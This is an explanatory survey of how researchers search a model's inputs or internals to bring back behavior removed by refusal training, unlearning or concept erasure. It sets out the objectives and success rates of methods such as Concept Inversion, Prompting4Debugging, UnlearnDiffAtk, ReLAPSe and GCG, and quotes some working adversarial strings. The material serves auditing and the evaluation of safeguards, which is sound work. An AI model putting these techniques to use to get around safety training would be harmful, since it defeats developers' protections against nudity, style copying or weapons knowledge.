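# Searching a model's internals for inputs that bring back suppressed behavior

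## Suppressed behavior, input searches and levels of access

Companies that build image generators and language models often train a finished model further so that it stops producing certain content, such as nudity, a living artist's style or instructions for making weapons. Researchers who have the model's weights (the numbers set in training that determine what it computes) can search for inputs that bring the content back. For example, Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, devised a way to alter the image generator Stable Diffusion so that it no longer painted in Vincent van Gogh's style. Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *To Generate or Not?*, tested a model altered this way. The prompt "wheatfield with crows by vincent van gogh" failed to produce the style, but putting the string "leonardnon pedro" in front of it brought the style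 back without any change to the weights.

### Refusal training, unlearning and concept erasure

Refusal training is fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) that teaches a language model to decline certain requests. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI long trained its models either to comply fully or to refuse outright, depending on what the user seemed to intend. The paper also shows that refusal can depend on how a request is worded. OpenAI's o3 model gave the electrical settings for igniting a pyrotechnic material at a distance in response to a dry technical prompt, but refused when a prompt for the same settings opened with "Tell me how to light". For GPT-5, OpenAI switched to rewarding the model for the quality of its answer instead of training it to judge the request. The reward is $r = h \cdot s$, where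 $h$ scores helpfulness and $s$ scores safety, both from 0 to 1, so an answer that scores 0 for safety earns no reward however helpful it is. This method still trains the model in what to say and does not aim to remove knowledge from it.

Unlearning, in the broad sense now common in the literature, is further training or editing meant to remove specific knowledge or abilities from a trained model. Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, ask that the updated model neither show nor retain what a set of examples contains, while keeping its other abilities. Some methods lower the probability of particular outputs, some scramble the model's internal activations (the intermediate values it computes before producing an output) when a forbidden topic comes up, and some overwrite a fact with a replacement.

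Concept erasure is unlearning applied to an image generator so that it no longer draws a given object, style, person or type of content. The method of Gandikota and colleagues needs only the concept's name and no training images. It has two versions. One changes only the cross-attention weights, through which the text of the prompt steers the picture. This version removes Van Gogh's style when the prompt names him and mostly leaves other artists' styles alone, so its erasure is tied to the artist's name by design. The other version changes the remaining weights and removes the style more globally, but it also damages other artists' styles. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) makes a related distinction between erasure that makes the concept's images less likely and erasure that interferes with the model's internal guidance from prompt to picture.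 If erasure works only by interference, the model may still be able to draw the concept when given a different input.

### Suppression, deletion and the retraining standard

Suppression means that training makes a behavior rare on ordinary inputs but leaves the means to produce it in the model. Deletion means that the model behaves, under any input, like one that never learned the material. A recovery is the return of a suppressed behavior after a search or some other intervention. *Suppression or Deletion* (2026), a study of image classifiers, uses the same terms and points out that metrics based on outputs cannot distinguish suppression from deletion.

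The reference point for deletion is a second model that developers train from scratch without the material. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, give the formal version. Let $D$ be the training data and $F$ the forget set, the part whose influence has to go. Let $\Theta'$ be the model after unlearning and $\Theta_R$ a model trained on $D \setminus F$, everything except $F$. Training involves chance (random starting weights, random order of the data), so the comparison is between probability distributions $P$ over models. Exact unlearning requires

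$$P(\Theta') = P(\Theta_R),$$

and approximate unlearning requires only that some distance between the two stay under a tolerance:

$$\mathrm{Dist}\big(P(\Theta'), P(\Theta_R)\big) \le \tau.$$

The distance can compare the models' parameters or their behavior over some distribution of prompts, and this choice matters a lot. If the distribution contains mostly ordinary prompts, a suppressed model may measure as very close to the retrained one, because the prompts on which they differ contribute little to the distance. The definition of deletion avoids this problem by including the words "under any input", but this also makes deletion very hard to verify.

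Yoon and colleagues would reserve the term "machine unlearning" for methods that aim at this standard, and many methods called unlearning do not. A request to forget "harmful behavior" doesn't specify a forget set, because someone still has to decide whether it covers only weapon recipes or much of chemistry as well. Forgetting Van Gogh's style poses a milder version of this problem. Gandikota and colleagues note that a model may have learned a visual concept from a large and unknown subset of its training images, so nobody can simply remove those images and retrain.

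Retraining without the unwanted data also guarantees less than it seems to. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) points out that a model may still draw something very like Spiderman after its developers remove every copyrighted image of him, because generative models combine what they learned elsewhere. Stable Diffusion 2.0 may be an example. Its makers filtered explicit images out of the training data, and training took 150,000 GPU-hours. When Gandikota and colleagues ran 4,703 risky prompts through versions 1.4 and 2.0, a nudity detector flagged 796 images from version 1.4 and 417 from version 2.0. The filter may have missed some pictures, or the model may have generalized from innocent ones; the counts are not enough to tell which. Either way, the appearance of forbidden content does not by itself prove that deletion failed. The test is whether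 the content appears more readily than it would in the retrained model.

Papers usually report recoveries as an attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the suppressed behavior appears. Some papers also count attempts that succeed without any search. For example, Zhang and colleagues report a rate of 32% for the erased Van Gogh style by their strictest count, including 2 percentage points from attempts that needed no added tokens.

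### Searching with the weights fixed

Write $\theta$ for the weights, $x$ for the input and $L(\text{target} \mid x; \theta)$ for a loss, a number that falls as the target output becomes more probable given $x$. The search looks for

$$x^{*} = \arg\min_{x} L(\text{target} \mid x; \theta).$$

To do this efficiently it uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, $\nabla_x L$, which tells how the loss would respond to a small change in each component of $x$. The calculation is the one that ordinary training uses, except that training follows the gradient with respect to the weights. With a step size $\alpha$, one step of each looks like this:

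$$\text{search: } x \leftarrow x - \alpha \nabla_x L \qquad\qquad \text{fine-tuning: } \theta \leftarrow \theta - \alpha \nabla_\theta L$$

Fine-tuning and input search can produce the same output but support different conclusions. Fine-tuning on texts about pathogens can teach a model about pathogens, so a correct answer afterwards may be new knowledge. An input search doesn't change the weights. Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) base their test of failed unlearning on this difference in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*. They count a recovery only if it leaves the weights alone or updates them on data that has little or nothing to do with the forgotten topic. A recovery that passes this test may still not come entirely from the model, because the search optimizes the input toward the target and the input may carry some information of its own.

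What $L$ is depends on the type of model. Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model, an image generator that starts from random noise and removes it step by step, guided by a text prompt. In training, the developer encodes an image as a compact array $z$, adds random noise $\epsilon$ in an amount set by a time step $t$, and has the network predict that noise from the noisy array $z_t$ and the caption $c$. The noise-prediction loss is the squared error, averaged over images, captions, time steps and noise:

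$$L = \mathbb{E}_{z, c, t, \epsilon}\,\big\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, c, t) \big\rVert_2^2 .$$

Both the erasure and the search work through these noise predictions. Gandikota and colleagues keep a frozen copy of the original model, with weights $\theta_0$, and train the new weights $\theta$ toward

$$\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c, t) \leftarrow \epsilon_{\theta_0}(z_t, t) - \eta\,\big[\epsilon_{\theta_0}(z_t, c, t) - \epsilon_{\theta_0}(z_t, t)\big].$$

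The bracket is the pull that the prompt $c$, here the artist's name, exerts on the original model's prediction. The minus sign makes the new model go the other way, with strength $\eta$. Nothing in this objective directly constrains prompts other than $c$, and those are where the search looks. Zhang and colleagues pick a target image that contains the erased content (a picture from the internet will do), add noise to it, and adjust a new prompt $c'$ until the erased model predicts that noise well:

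$$\min_{c'} \; \mathbb{E}_{t, \epsilon}\,\big\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z^{\text{target}}_t, c', t) \big\rVert_2^2 .$$

A low error means that the target image is a likely output of the erased model given $c'$. Only the search uses the target image; the model then generates the final picture from noise and the new prompt.

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The loss for a target text $o = (o_1, \dots, o_n)$ adds up over those steps:

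$$L(o \mid x; \theta) = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_\theta(o_i \mid x, o_1, \dots, o_{i-1}).$$

Jones, Dragan and colleagues (2023), in *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization*, treat auditing as a search of this kind, over prompts and outputs together. They look for pairs in which the model, always choosing its most probable next token, continues the prompt with the output. Because that choice jumps from one token to another, it has no useful gradient, so they raise the log-probability of the output instead. Once the whole output has a probability above one half, the model is certain to produce it. In one test on GPT-2, a small early OpenAI model, they fixed the output as a US senator's name and searched for a prompt that would produce it. For "Rick Scott", the search returned "Florida governor".

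### Soft and typed prompts

A model does not compute on tokens directly. It first turns each one into an embedding, a vector of numbers, and a gradient can nudge those numbers by any small amount. This gives the easiest search. A soft prompt consists of input embeddings that the search optimizes directly and that need not match any text a user could type. Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021), in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, used soft prompts for a harmless purpose, adapting a frozen language model to new tasks. Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024), in *Soft Prompt Threats*, turned the technique on refusal-trained and unlearned models. They append free embeddings $e$ to the user's request and repeat

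$$e \leftarrow e - \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_e L),$$

which moves every number by the same amount in whichever direction lowers the loss. The target is usually just the opening of a compliant reply. For one set of unlearned facts it was "Sure, the answer is", which leaves the answer itself for the model to supply.

A typed prompt is made of real tokens, so a user could enter it. Searching for one is harder than searching for a soft prompt, because tokens come from a fixed list with nothing in between. If a good soft prompt is rounded to the nearest tokens at the end of the search, its effect largely disappears. Wen, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Hard Prompts Made Easy*, round during the search instead. They keep a continuous prompt in memory, replace each vector with the embedding of its nearest real token, compute the gradient there, and apply that gradient to the continuous version.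 Jones and colleagues change one token at a time. Trying every token in the vocabulary would take one run of the model per candidate, so they rank the candidates with a quick gradient-based approximation and compute the exact score only for the best few. "Leonardnon pedro" was found by a search that maps embeddings back to real tokens, as Wen's does.

Only someone who can feed vectors into the model can use a soft prompt. Finding a typed prompt may require access to the model's weights, but anyone can use it afterwards. It can also work on a different model. Jones and colleagues found that prompts from their GPT-2 searches often caused similar failures in the larger GPT-3.

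### Levels of access

How much of this an outside auditor can do depends on the access the developer gives. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) sorts access by the tests it permits, roughly as follows.

| What the auditor gets | What the auditor can do with it |
|---|---|
| Outputs only | Run test sets, write prompts by hand, try prompts found on other models, search by trial and error |
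| Output probabilities | Guide a search by how probable the target becomes, even when the model does not yet produce it |
| Gradients and activations | Run gradient searches for soft and typed prompts, study the model's internal workings, alter activations while it runs |
| Permission to change weights | Fine-tune the model or remove parts of it, and see what returns |

Black-box access, the first row of the table, lets the auditor only send inputs and see outputs. White-box access covers the weights, activations and gradients, and so allows everything in the table. Grey-box access falls between the two, and its limits are vague. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) classes fine-tuning on the auditor's own data as grey-box, whereas Casper and colleagues treat it as a white-box method. Model tampering,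 which tests a model by changing its activations or weights instead of its input, belongs to the last two rows.

Black-box access, the first row, is typical of current third-party evaluations, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). Outside auditors' time is also short. Charnock and colleagues report that outside testers had about a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, while the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks for at least 20 business days for most evaluations.

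### Two disputed questions

Researchers disagree about what a recovery proves. The search may have reached something that training had only hidden, or the optimizer may have had enough freedom to push the model into outputs it could have produced without ever learning the material. In principle, a test based on the retraining standard could distinguish the two, but it requires a model that never saw the material, which few developers have. Researchers would run the same search on both models and count as evidence of suppression only what they recover from the original model beyond what they recover from the other.

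Papers also disagree about whether an auditor without the weights can make a credible safety claim. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025) notes that testing only inputs and outputs gives a lower bound on a model's worst behavior, since an untested prompt may produce something worse than any tested one. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, because black-box results reflect how the system behaves in practice, and leaves open when an auditor needs more. That link to practice can't be assumed for results from a soft prompt, which no user could type.

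## The case that erased images remain in the model

Gandikota and colleagues presented their method, Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), as a permanent change that "cannot be circumvented even if a user has access to model weights". They were comparing it with safety filters, which anyone with the code can switch off, whereas ESD has no switch. But before the year ended, several groups had used the weights to bring erased content back. They gave much the same explanation, that erasure cuts the link from a name to a concept but leaves the concept in the model. Pham, Marshall and colleagues (2023), in *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models*, suspect that the methods amount to "input filtering". On this view, an erased model fails to draw the concept when given the targeted words or their close relatives, but can still draw it when some other input leads to it.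 Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) similarly write in *TINA+* that current methods often "obscure concepts by severing text-image links" and leave the visual knowledge in place.

### What the ESD training target covers

The goal that Gandikota and colleagues start from is broad. They want an image $x$ to become rarer the more plainly it shows the concept $c$:

$$P_\theta(x) \propto \frac{P_{\theta_0}(x)}{P_{\theta_0}(c \mid x)^{\eta}}.$$

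The denominator holds the probability, according to the original model $\theta_0$, that the image deserves the label $c$, and $\eta$ sets the strength of the erasure. No prompt appears on the left side, so pictures in Van Gogh's style ought to become rare whatever the user types. Next they use Bayes' rule to replace $P(c \mid x)$ with $P(x \mid c)P(c)/P(x)$, and take the gradient of the logarithm:

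$$\nabla \log P_{\theta_0}(x) - \eta\,\big[\nabla \log P_{\theta_0}(x \mid c) - \nabla \log P_{\theta_0}(x)\big].$$

A diffusion model's noise prediction estimates a gradient of this kind, up to a factor that depends only on the time step. Replacing the gradients with noise predictions gives ESD's fine-tuning target, which is the original model's prediction without a prompt, minus $\eta$ times the change in that prediction when the model is prompted with $c$. The loss is the squared distance between this target and the new model's prediction $\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c, t)$.

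The training objective is narrower than the original goal. The frozen original model supplies the whole target, and the new weights $\theta$ enter only through the prediction for the prompt $c$. The noisy images $z_t$ also come from running the new model partway on $c$. In all 1,000 training steps, the loss never depends on the new model's prediction for a different prompt $c'$.

Images from other prompts do change somewhat, because all prompts share the same weights, and some of this spillover is welcome. To erase nudity, Gandikota and colleagues tuned the weights outside cross-attention so that the effect would reach prompts that never mention it. The number of flagged images on the 4,703 risky prompts fell from 796 to 134. But the spillover also affects unrelated concepts. When they erased ten classes of object, one per model, the share of pictures in which a classifier recognized the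 erased class fell from 78.2% to 12.6%, and the share for the remaining classes fell from 78.2% to 63.2%. Raising $\eta$ from 1 to 10 increased the reduction in nudity from 83% to 92%, but it also increased the loss of accuracy on ordinary objects from 7% to 34%. A developer who wants a usable model therefore has good reason to keep an erasure narrow. *A Concept is More Than a Word* (2026), a paper on a competing erasure method, mainly criticizes this narrowness and replaces the single keyword with a distribution.

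Petsiuk and Saenko (2024), in *Concept Arithmetics for Circumventing Concept Inhibition in Diffusion Models*, turn the narrowness into a formula. Let $g^*(c)$ be the pull that a prompt $c$ exerts on the original model's noise prediction, $g(c)$ the pull after erasure, and $y_0$ the output that the developer trained in as a replacement. Then

$$g(c) = \lambda(c)\,y_0 + (1 - \lambda(c))\,g^*(c), \qquad \lambda(c) = \exp\!\big(-|c - c_{\text{erased}}| / \sigma^2\big),$$

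so the erasure is complete at the erased prompt and fades with distance from it. They assume this decay and do not measure it; their ground is that the training loss acts only at the erased prompt. If they are right, one can put the concept together from prompts far away. To get a zebra out of a model that has lost zebras, ask for a cake in the shape of a zebra and subtract the cake:

$$g(\text{a cake in the shape of a zebra}) - g(\text{a cake}) \approx g^*(\text{zebra}).$$

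This works only where the pulls of separate prompts add up in the original model, which they do for some concepts. It requires no optimization or access to the weights, only an interface that lets the user combine several prompts in one picture, which some commercial services offer. Petsiuk and Saenko tried three weight-editing methods on objects, and combining prompts made the erased objects appear more often with all three, though the increase was smaller when the developer's fine-tuning had run for twice as long. The prompt contains the word "zebra", and the method still works when most of the prompt is about cake.

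### Concept Inversion: one new word

Pham and colleagues gave their search the name Concept Inversion. It adapts Textual Inversion, a technique for adding a new "word" to a frozen image generator from a few example pictures. The searcher collects images of the erased concept from the web (six for an artist's style, 30 for an object) and invents a placeholder word whose embedding is a free vector $v$. The search adds noise to the images, has the erased model predict that noise from a prompt $c(v)$ containing the placeholder, and adjusts $v$ alone:

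$$v^* = \arg\min_{v}\; \mathbb{E}_{z, t, \epsilon}\,\big\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, c(v), t) \big\rVert_2^2 .$$

After 1,000 steps, the vector can be used like any other word, as in "A photo of a [new word]", so it is in effect a one-token soft prompt.

They tested it on seven erasure methods and the same ten kinds of object that Gandikota and colleagues had used, including cassette players and tench, a type of fish. For each object they generated 500 pictures, first with the object's name and then with the learned word, and a standard image classifier counted how many showed the object. With the original model, 77.9% of the pictures generated from the name alone were classified as showing the object.

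| Erasure method | How it works | Object's name | Learned word |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | Fine-tunes predictions away from the concept | 0.2% | 60.1% |
| Unified Concept Editing (UCE) | Computes new cross-attention weights directly | 2.9% | 59.4% |
| Ablating Concepts | Fine-tunes the name toward a substitute | 0.04% | 45.5% |
| Forget-Me-Not | Fine-tunes to weaken attention to the name | 3.9% | 44.6% |
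| Selective Amnesia | Fine-tunes toward substitute images while protecting other abilities | 10.6% | 40.3% |
| Negative prompts | Steers generation, weights unchanged | 28.6% | 76.2% |
| Safe Latent Diffusion | Steers generation, weights unchanged | 23.0% | 79.5% |

Nobody altered the weights in the last two rows, so the objects are certainly still in them. These rows therefore can't be used to test for deletion, but they give a rough idea of how well the search does when the concept is fully present, which is between 76% and 80%. The estimate is rough because Pham and colleagues had to modify the search to get past the steering. The five methods that do alter weights end up between 40% and 60%. The search thus recovers a good part of the ability, but the averages don't show whether the large part still missing is gone or just harder to find.

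The averages also include some complete failures. With Forget-Me-Not, the learned word brought parachutes back to 93.4%, but it didn't bring back churches or English springer spaniels at all. Pham and colleagues attribute their few unrecoverable cases to damage, arguing that such models can produce bad images even on unrelated prompts and so are useless anyway. That may be right, but the sample pictures they print all come from a prompt asking for a Van Gogh, the erased style, so they don't show whether unrelated prompts also produce bad images.

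Other kinds of content followed the same pattern. When 50 people rated on a five-point scale how well pictures matched an erased artist's style, the average across methods rose from 1.31 to 3.7 with the learned word. A celebrity detector recognized two erased actors in 67% of pictures, up from 8%. For nudity, a detector's average count was about 100 for the original model, about 26 after erasure, and 171 with the learned word. A count above the original model's can't measure how much survived. The researchers learned the word from nude pictures and added it to the front of every test prompt. Many of those prompts barely hint at nudity, so adding the word made them much stronger requests for it. A fair comparison would also test the original model on the same prompts, with a word learned in the same way added to the front.

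Pham and colleagues also found that a word embedding learned on a model with Van Gogh's style erased produces that style in the original Stable Diffusion. There would be little reason to expect this if the search had only exploited a quirk of the edited weights. They conclude that the concept has moved to a new location in embedding space. However, the transfer would look the same if the embedding just described the style well. To address this, they report control runs in which concepts rare or absent in training came out much worse.

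### Prompting4Debugging: copying the original model's predictions

A free vector is not something a user can type. Chin, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Prompting4Debugging*, looked for typed prompts and used the unerased model as a guide. They give the original model a prompt $P$ that produces the concept, keep the resulting image and add noise to it. Then they look for a prompt $P^*$ that makes the erased model predict the same noise from that noisy image as the original model does with $P$:

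$$\min_{P^*}\; \big\lVert \epsilon_{\theta_0}(z_t, P, t) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, P^*, t) \big\rVert_2^2 .$$

Two models that predict the same noise at every step will follow the same path from noise to picture. As it runs, the search rounds its vectors to the nearest vocabulary entries, as Wen and colleagues do, so that the prompt is made of real tokens. One version of the search writes 16 tokens from scratch, and the other keeps the original prompt and inserts a new token after every third token.

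Chin and colleagues count successes more strictly than most of this literature does. They first removed every prompt on which the erased model already produced the content, so their rates exclude successes that needed no search. They also tested random tokens in the same positions as the optimized ones. On an ESD model with French horns erased, prompts written from scratch produced a French horn in 0.5% of cases with 16 random tokens and 62.6% with 16 optimized tokens. For cars, the figures were 4.7% and 40.4%. The gap was much smaller when the tokens were inserted into the original prompt. Random insertions succeeded in 18.9% of cases for French horns and 22.7% for cars, and optimized ones in 29.5% and 34.9%. The prompts written from scratch are therefore better evidence, because random tokens alone so rarely produce the erased object. The French horn result is slightly weaker than it looks,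 however, because its 200 test cases are a single prompt repeated with different random seeds.

Chin and colleagues also took the strings that worked against ESD for nudity and tried them on the ordinary Stable Diffusion, where 81% of them worked. Most of the strings therefore don't depend on the edited weights. They are odd requests for nudity that both models respond to, roughly as the severed-link view predicts.

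Their tests of Safe Latent Diffusion show that a search can have a low success rate because the defense interferes with its optimizer. Against the strongest setting, the from-scratch search succeeded on 25.7% of prompts with the steering on throughout. When they switched the steering off during the search and back on for the final test, it succeeded on 41.0%, even though the model under test was the same.

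### UnlearnDiffAtk: the erased model as a classifier

Prompting4Debugging needs the original model, which is easy to get for Stable Diffusion but not for a product whose developer releases only the erased version. UnlearnDiffAtk, a search by Zhang and colleagues, needs only the erased model and one target image. They derive its objective by treating the erased model as an image classifier, and the derivation shows what a low loss means.

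Suppose we have a target image $x$ and a list of candidate prompts $c_1, \dots, c_m$, and want to know which prompt fits the image best. Bayes' rule gives

$$p_\theta(c_i \mid x) = \frac{p(c_i)\,p_\theta(x \mid c_i)}{\sum_j p(c_j)\,p_\theta(x \mid c_j)} .$$

If all prompts are equally likely beforehand, the factors $p(c_i)$ and $p(c_j)$ cancel. What remains is the probability of the image given each prompt. A diffusion model doesn't state this probability directly, but its noise-prediction loss is a stand-in. Write

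$$\ell(c) = \mathbb{E}_{t, \epsilon}\,\big\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, c, t) \big\rVert_2^2$$

for the loss on the target image with prompt $c$, where $x_t$ is the encoded image with noise added. The better the prompt explains the image, the easier the noise is to predict, and $p_\theta(x \mid c)$ is roughly proportional to $e^{-\ell(c)}$. Substituting this gives what the literature calls the diffusion classifier:

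$$p_\theta(c_i \mid x) \approx \frac{e^{-\ell(c_i)}}{\sum_j e^{-\ell(c_j)}} = \frac{1}{\sum_j e^{\,\ell(c_i) - \ell(c_j)}} .$$

Only differences between losses matter. Now let the prompt we are looking for, $c'$, be one of the candidates. To make the classifier choose it, we maximize $p_\theta(c' \mid x)$, which is the same as minimizing the denominator:

$$\min_{c'} \sum_j e^{\,\ell(c') - \ell(c_j)} .$$

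As it stands this would require running the model on every other prompt, and nobody has said which other prompts belong on the list. Zhang and colleagues get rid of them with an inequality. The exponential function is convex, so each term satisfies

$$e^{\,\ell(c') - \ell(c_j)} \le \tfrac{1}{2} e^{\,2\ell(c')} + \tfrac{1}{2} e^{-2\ell(c_j)} ,$$

and the second part does not contain $c'$. Dropping it leaves $e^{2\ell(c')}$, which is smallest exactly where $\ell(c')$ is smallest. So the final objective is simply to minimize $\ell(c')$, the erased model's noise-prediction loss on the target image.

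In an appendix they show that nothing is lost in this step when there are only two candidates, and the same is true for any fixed list. The term for $c'$ itself equals 1, and $e^{\ell(c')}$ factors out of the others, so the sum is $1 + e^{\ell(c')} \sum_{j} e^{-\ell(c_j)}$, where $j$ runs over the other candidates. The sum increases with $\ell(c')$, which is the only part of it the searcher can change.

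The resulting objective is the ordinary training loss of a diffusion model, with the prompt as the unknown. Concept Inversion minimizes the same loss, but it learns a free vector from several images, while this method looks for a few real tokens using one image. The classifier argument only ranks prompts against each other, so the best prompt on a list may still give the target image a very low probability. Researchers therefore need to generate images from the prompt and check them.

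The remaining difficulty is that tokens are discrete. Zhang and colleagues use projected gradient descent, which takes a step along the gradient and then moves the result back into the allowed set, here real text. *AEGIS* (2026), a paper on erasure that withstands such searches, describes the set as the probability simplex. In that picture each position in the prompt holds a list of weights over the whole vocabulary, none negative and all adding up to 1:

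$$u \in \Delta = \Big\{ u : u_k \ge 0,\; \sum_k u_k = 1 \Big\}.$$

A real token is a corner of this set, with weight 1 on one entry and 0 elsewhere. A gradient step can push some weights below zero or change their sum from 1, so the projection replaces them with the nearest valid list. The search must end at a corner. UnlearnDiffAtk runs 40 iterations for each prompt. It adds three tokens before the original prompt for styles and objects, and five for nudity and other harmful content.

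The table below shows the results against ESD next to Zhang and colleagues' own runs of Prompting4Debugging. Each row covers 50 prompts, except the nudity row, which covers 142.

| Erased from the model | No search | Prompting4Debugging | UnlearnDiffAtk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van Gogh's style (classifier's first guess) | 2% | 30% | 32% |
| Van Gogh's style (among first three guesses) | 16% | 78% | 76% |
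| Church | 14% | 56% | 60% |
| Parachute | 4% | 48% | 54% |
| Tench | 2% | 28% | 36% |
| Garbage truck | 2% | 20% | 24% |
| Nudity | 20% | 70% | 76% |

UnlearnDiffAtk took about 39 minutes per prompt for Van Gogh's style and 31 for objects on a single graphics card, roughly a quarter less than Prompting4Debugging. Dropping the second model did not lower the success rate. The source of the target images also made little difference. When they came from Stable Diffusion 2.1 instead of 1.4, the version the ESD model is built on, the success rate stayed at 60% for churches and rose to 34% for Van Gogh's style.

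Because the last column includes prompts that worked without any search, the search itself added only 30 percentage points on Van Gogh and 46 on churches. This distinction matters more for other erasure methods. With UCE, the rate for Van Gogh is 94%, but 62% of the prompts produced his style without a search, so most of what UCE failed to erase was not hidden.

A comparison in the appendix weakens the claim that the attack succeeded because it had access to the weights. For nudity, Zhang and colleagues also tried random tokens, allowing 40 tries to match the 40 iterations of the optimization. Random tokens succeeded 57.75% of the time, against 76.05% for optimized tokens and 20.42% for plain prompts, so they produced about two thirds of the gain. This supports the severed-link view, since it suggests that an erasure can be so narrow that almost any disturbance of the prompt gets around it.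 But it also means that a patient tester with no access to the weights would have found most of these failures. Zhang and colleagues did not run the comparison for Van Gogh or the objects, where plain prompts succeed much less often and random tokens might do far worse.

*Concept Score Relearning* (Tae, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) recently re-ran both searches on an ESD version of Stable Diffusion 1.4 and found much lower rates, using a strict detector that counts only explicit nudity. The rate was 0.7% with plain prompts, 3.5% with UnlearnDiffAtk and 5.3% with Prompting4Debugging. On a model treated with Ablating Concepts, both searches scored 0%, below the 10.5% for plain prompts. That could not happen under Zhang and colleagues' way of counting, which credits the search with every prompt that works without it. Tae and colleagues were also comparing these searches with their own method,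 which changes the weights, and competing methods often get less careful tuning. Still, the 76% for nudity looks like the least secure number in the table.

### ReLAPSe: a language model that writes the prompts

Both searches for typed prompts start afresh with each prompt and tend to produce gibberish. Kolton, Marzol and colleagues (2026), in *ReLAPSe*, hand the writing to a language model with seven billion parameters and train it by reinforcement learning, which makes outputs more likely when they earn a high reward. The language model receives the original prompt and proposes a new prompt $y$. The reward is the amount by which $y$ lowers the erased model's noise-prediction loss on a target image, compared with an empty prompt $\varnothing$:

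$$R(y) = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \Big( \big\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_{t_k}, \varnothing, t_k) \big\rVert_2^2 - \big\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_{t_k}, y, t_k) \big\rVert_2^2 \Big),$$

averaged over $K = 12$ time steps. The language model writes eight prompts at a time, and training compares each reward with the rest of its group:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R(y_i) - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)} .$$

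Prompts with a positive $\hat{A}_i$ become more likely and the others less likely. The first term of the reward does not depend on $y$, so for a given image and noise the best prompt is again the one with the lowest noise-prediction loss. Kolton and colleagues kept UnlearnDiffAtk's objective and changed the search method, so they need only the value of the erased model's loss, not its gradient with respect to the input. That is less than full white-box access, but much more than an ordinary user gets.

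One version trains the language model separately for each target image, for up to 1,000 steps, and stops as soon as a prompt works. Its success rate against ESD was 44% for Van Gogh's style by the classifier's first guess, 96% for churches, 98% for parachutes, 64% for tench and 82% for garbage trucks. The other version trains a single language model on all the targets together, which can then write prompts without further search. Its success rate was 34% for Van Gogh, 84% for churches and 50% for garbage trucks. For nudity, the per-image version succeeded in 19% of cases against EraseDiff and the shared version in 0%, but the rates were 94% and 85% against AdvUnlearn, even though it was designed to resist prompt searches.

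The comparison with older searches is slightly uneven. Kolton and colleagues sample several prompts for each test case and count a success if any of them works, while they copy the rates for UnlearnDiffAtk from earlier papers. But extra tries alone are unlikely to explain the rise from 24% to 82% for garbage trucks. UnlearnDiffAtk's low rate had made that erasure look fairly solid, but it now seems to reflect the limits of adding three tokens.

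For the original "Parachute in a forest canopy", one of the language model's answers began "colorful parachute gently floating among the lush green leaves", which, surprisingly, still names the parachute. If prompts like this one account for many of the successes, ESD cut the link to the images only from short, plain requests, not from the name itself, and a user could get past it by accident with a more descriptive prompt. Kolton and colleagues do not report how many of the successful prompts still contain the name, or how often an untrained language model's paraphrases would have worked.

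### Searching without text

All of these recoveries work through the prompt, but Xiang and colleagues leave it empty and search the starting noise instead. Stable Diffusion can run in a deterministic mode in which the same noise always produces the same picture. They can therefore start with a picture of the erased concept and work backwards, step by step, to noise from which the erased model would produce it. An optimizer corrects the small errors that build up along the way. Xiang and colleagues tested twelve erasure methods and found that this search kept working where text searches had largely stopped. If the result stands, it is the most direct support for the view that the images remain in the model after their names stop producing them, because the search doesn't rely on finding a new name for the concept.

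However, the starting noise is an array as large as the encoded picture, so it can carry much of the picture itself. Xiang and colleagues found that, without constraints, their search could get a recognizable image of the target out of an untrained model with random weights. Along these false routes from the image back to noise, the arrays had far less energy (roughly, the average squared size of their numbers) than a genuinely noised image has at the same step. The current version of their search penalizes such routes, which suppressed the false recoveries in control runs with random models.

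## The case that unlearned knowledge and traits remain in language models

When a search looks for inputs to an image model, the input it finds can contain part of the picture, which is why Xiang and colleagues needed control runs with random models. Knowledge in a language model is easier to test. A question about biology has a right answer, and if one short string makes a model answer hundreds of different questions correctly, the string can hardly contain all the answers. Dispositions, or tendencies to respond in a certain way, are harder to judge because almost any capable model can write reckless advice when a prompt plainly asks for it. A search that produces such advice may have found a hidden tendency or just another prompt that requests the advice.

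Researchers were using prompts to test what language models know before they tried to make the models forget. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?*, pointed out that a model may fail to complete "Obama is a _ by profession" and do better with "Obama worked as a _". Any single prompt therefore gives only a lower bound on the model's knowledge. Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020), in *AutoPrompt*, used gradients to search for a few "trigger" tokens that made the right answers more probable when added to every question of a given type. On a standard test of facts, their prompts got 43.3% right, compared with 34.1% for the best previous single prompt, with no change to the weights. The same reasoning applies to unlearning, since a model that fails on some prompts afterward may still have the knowledge and reveal it on others.

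### Greedy coordinate gradient search

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced greedy coordinate gradient search (GCG), a successor to AutoPrompt designed to get past refusal training. Most later work on searching for typed prompts adapts GCG or uses it as a baseline.

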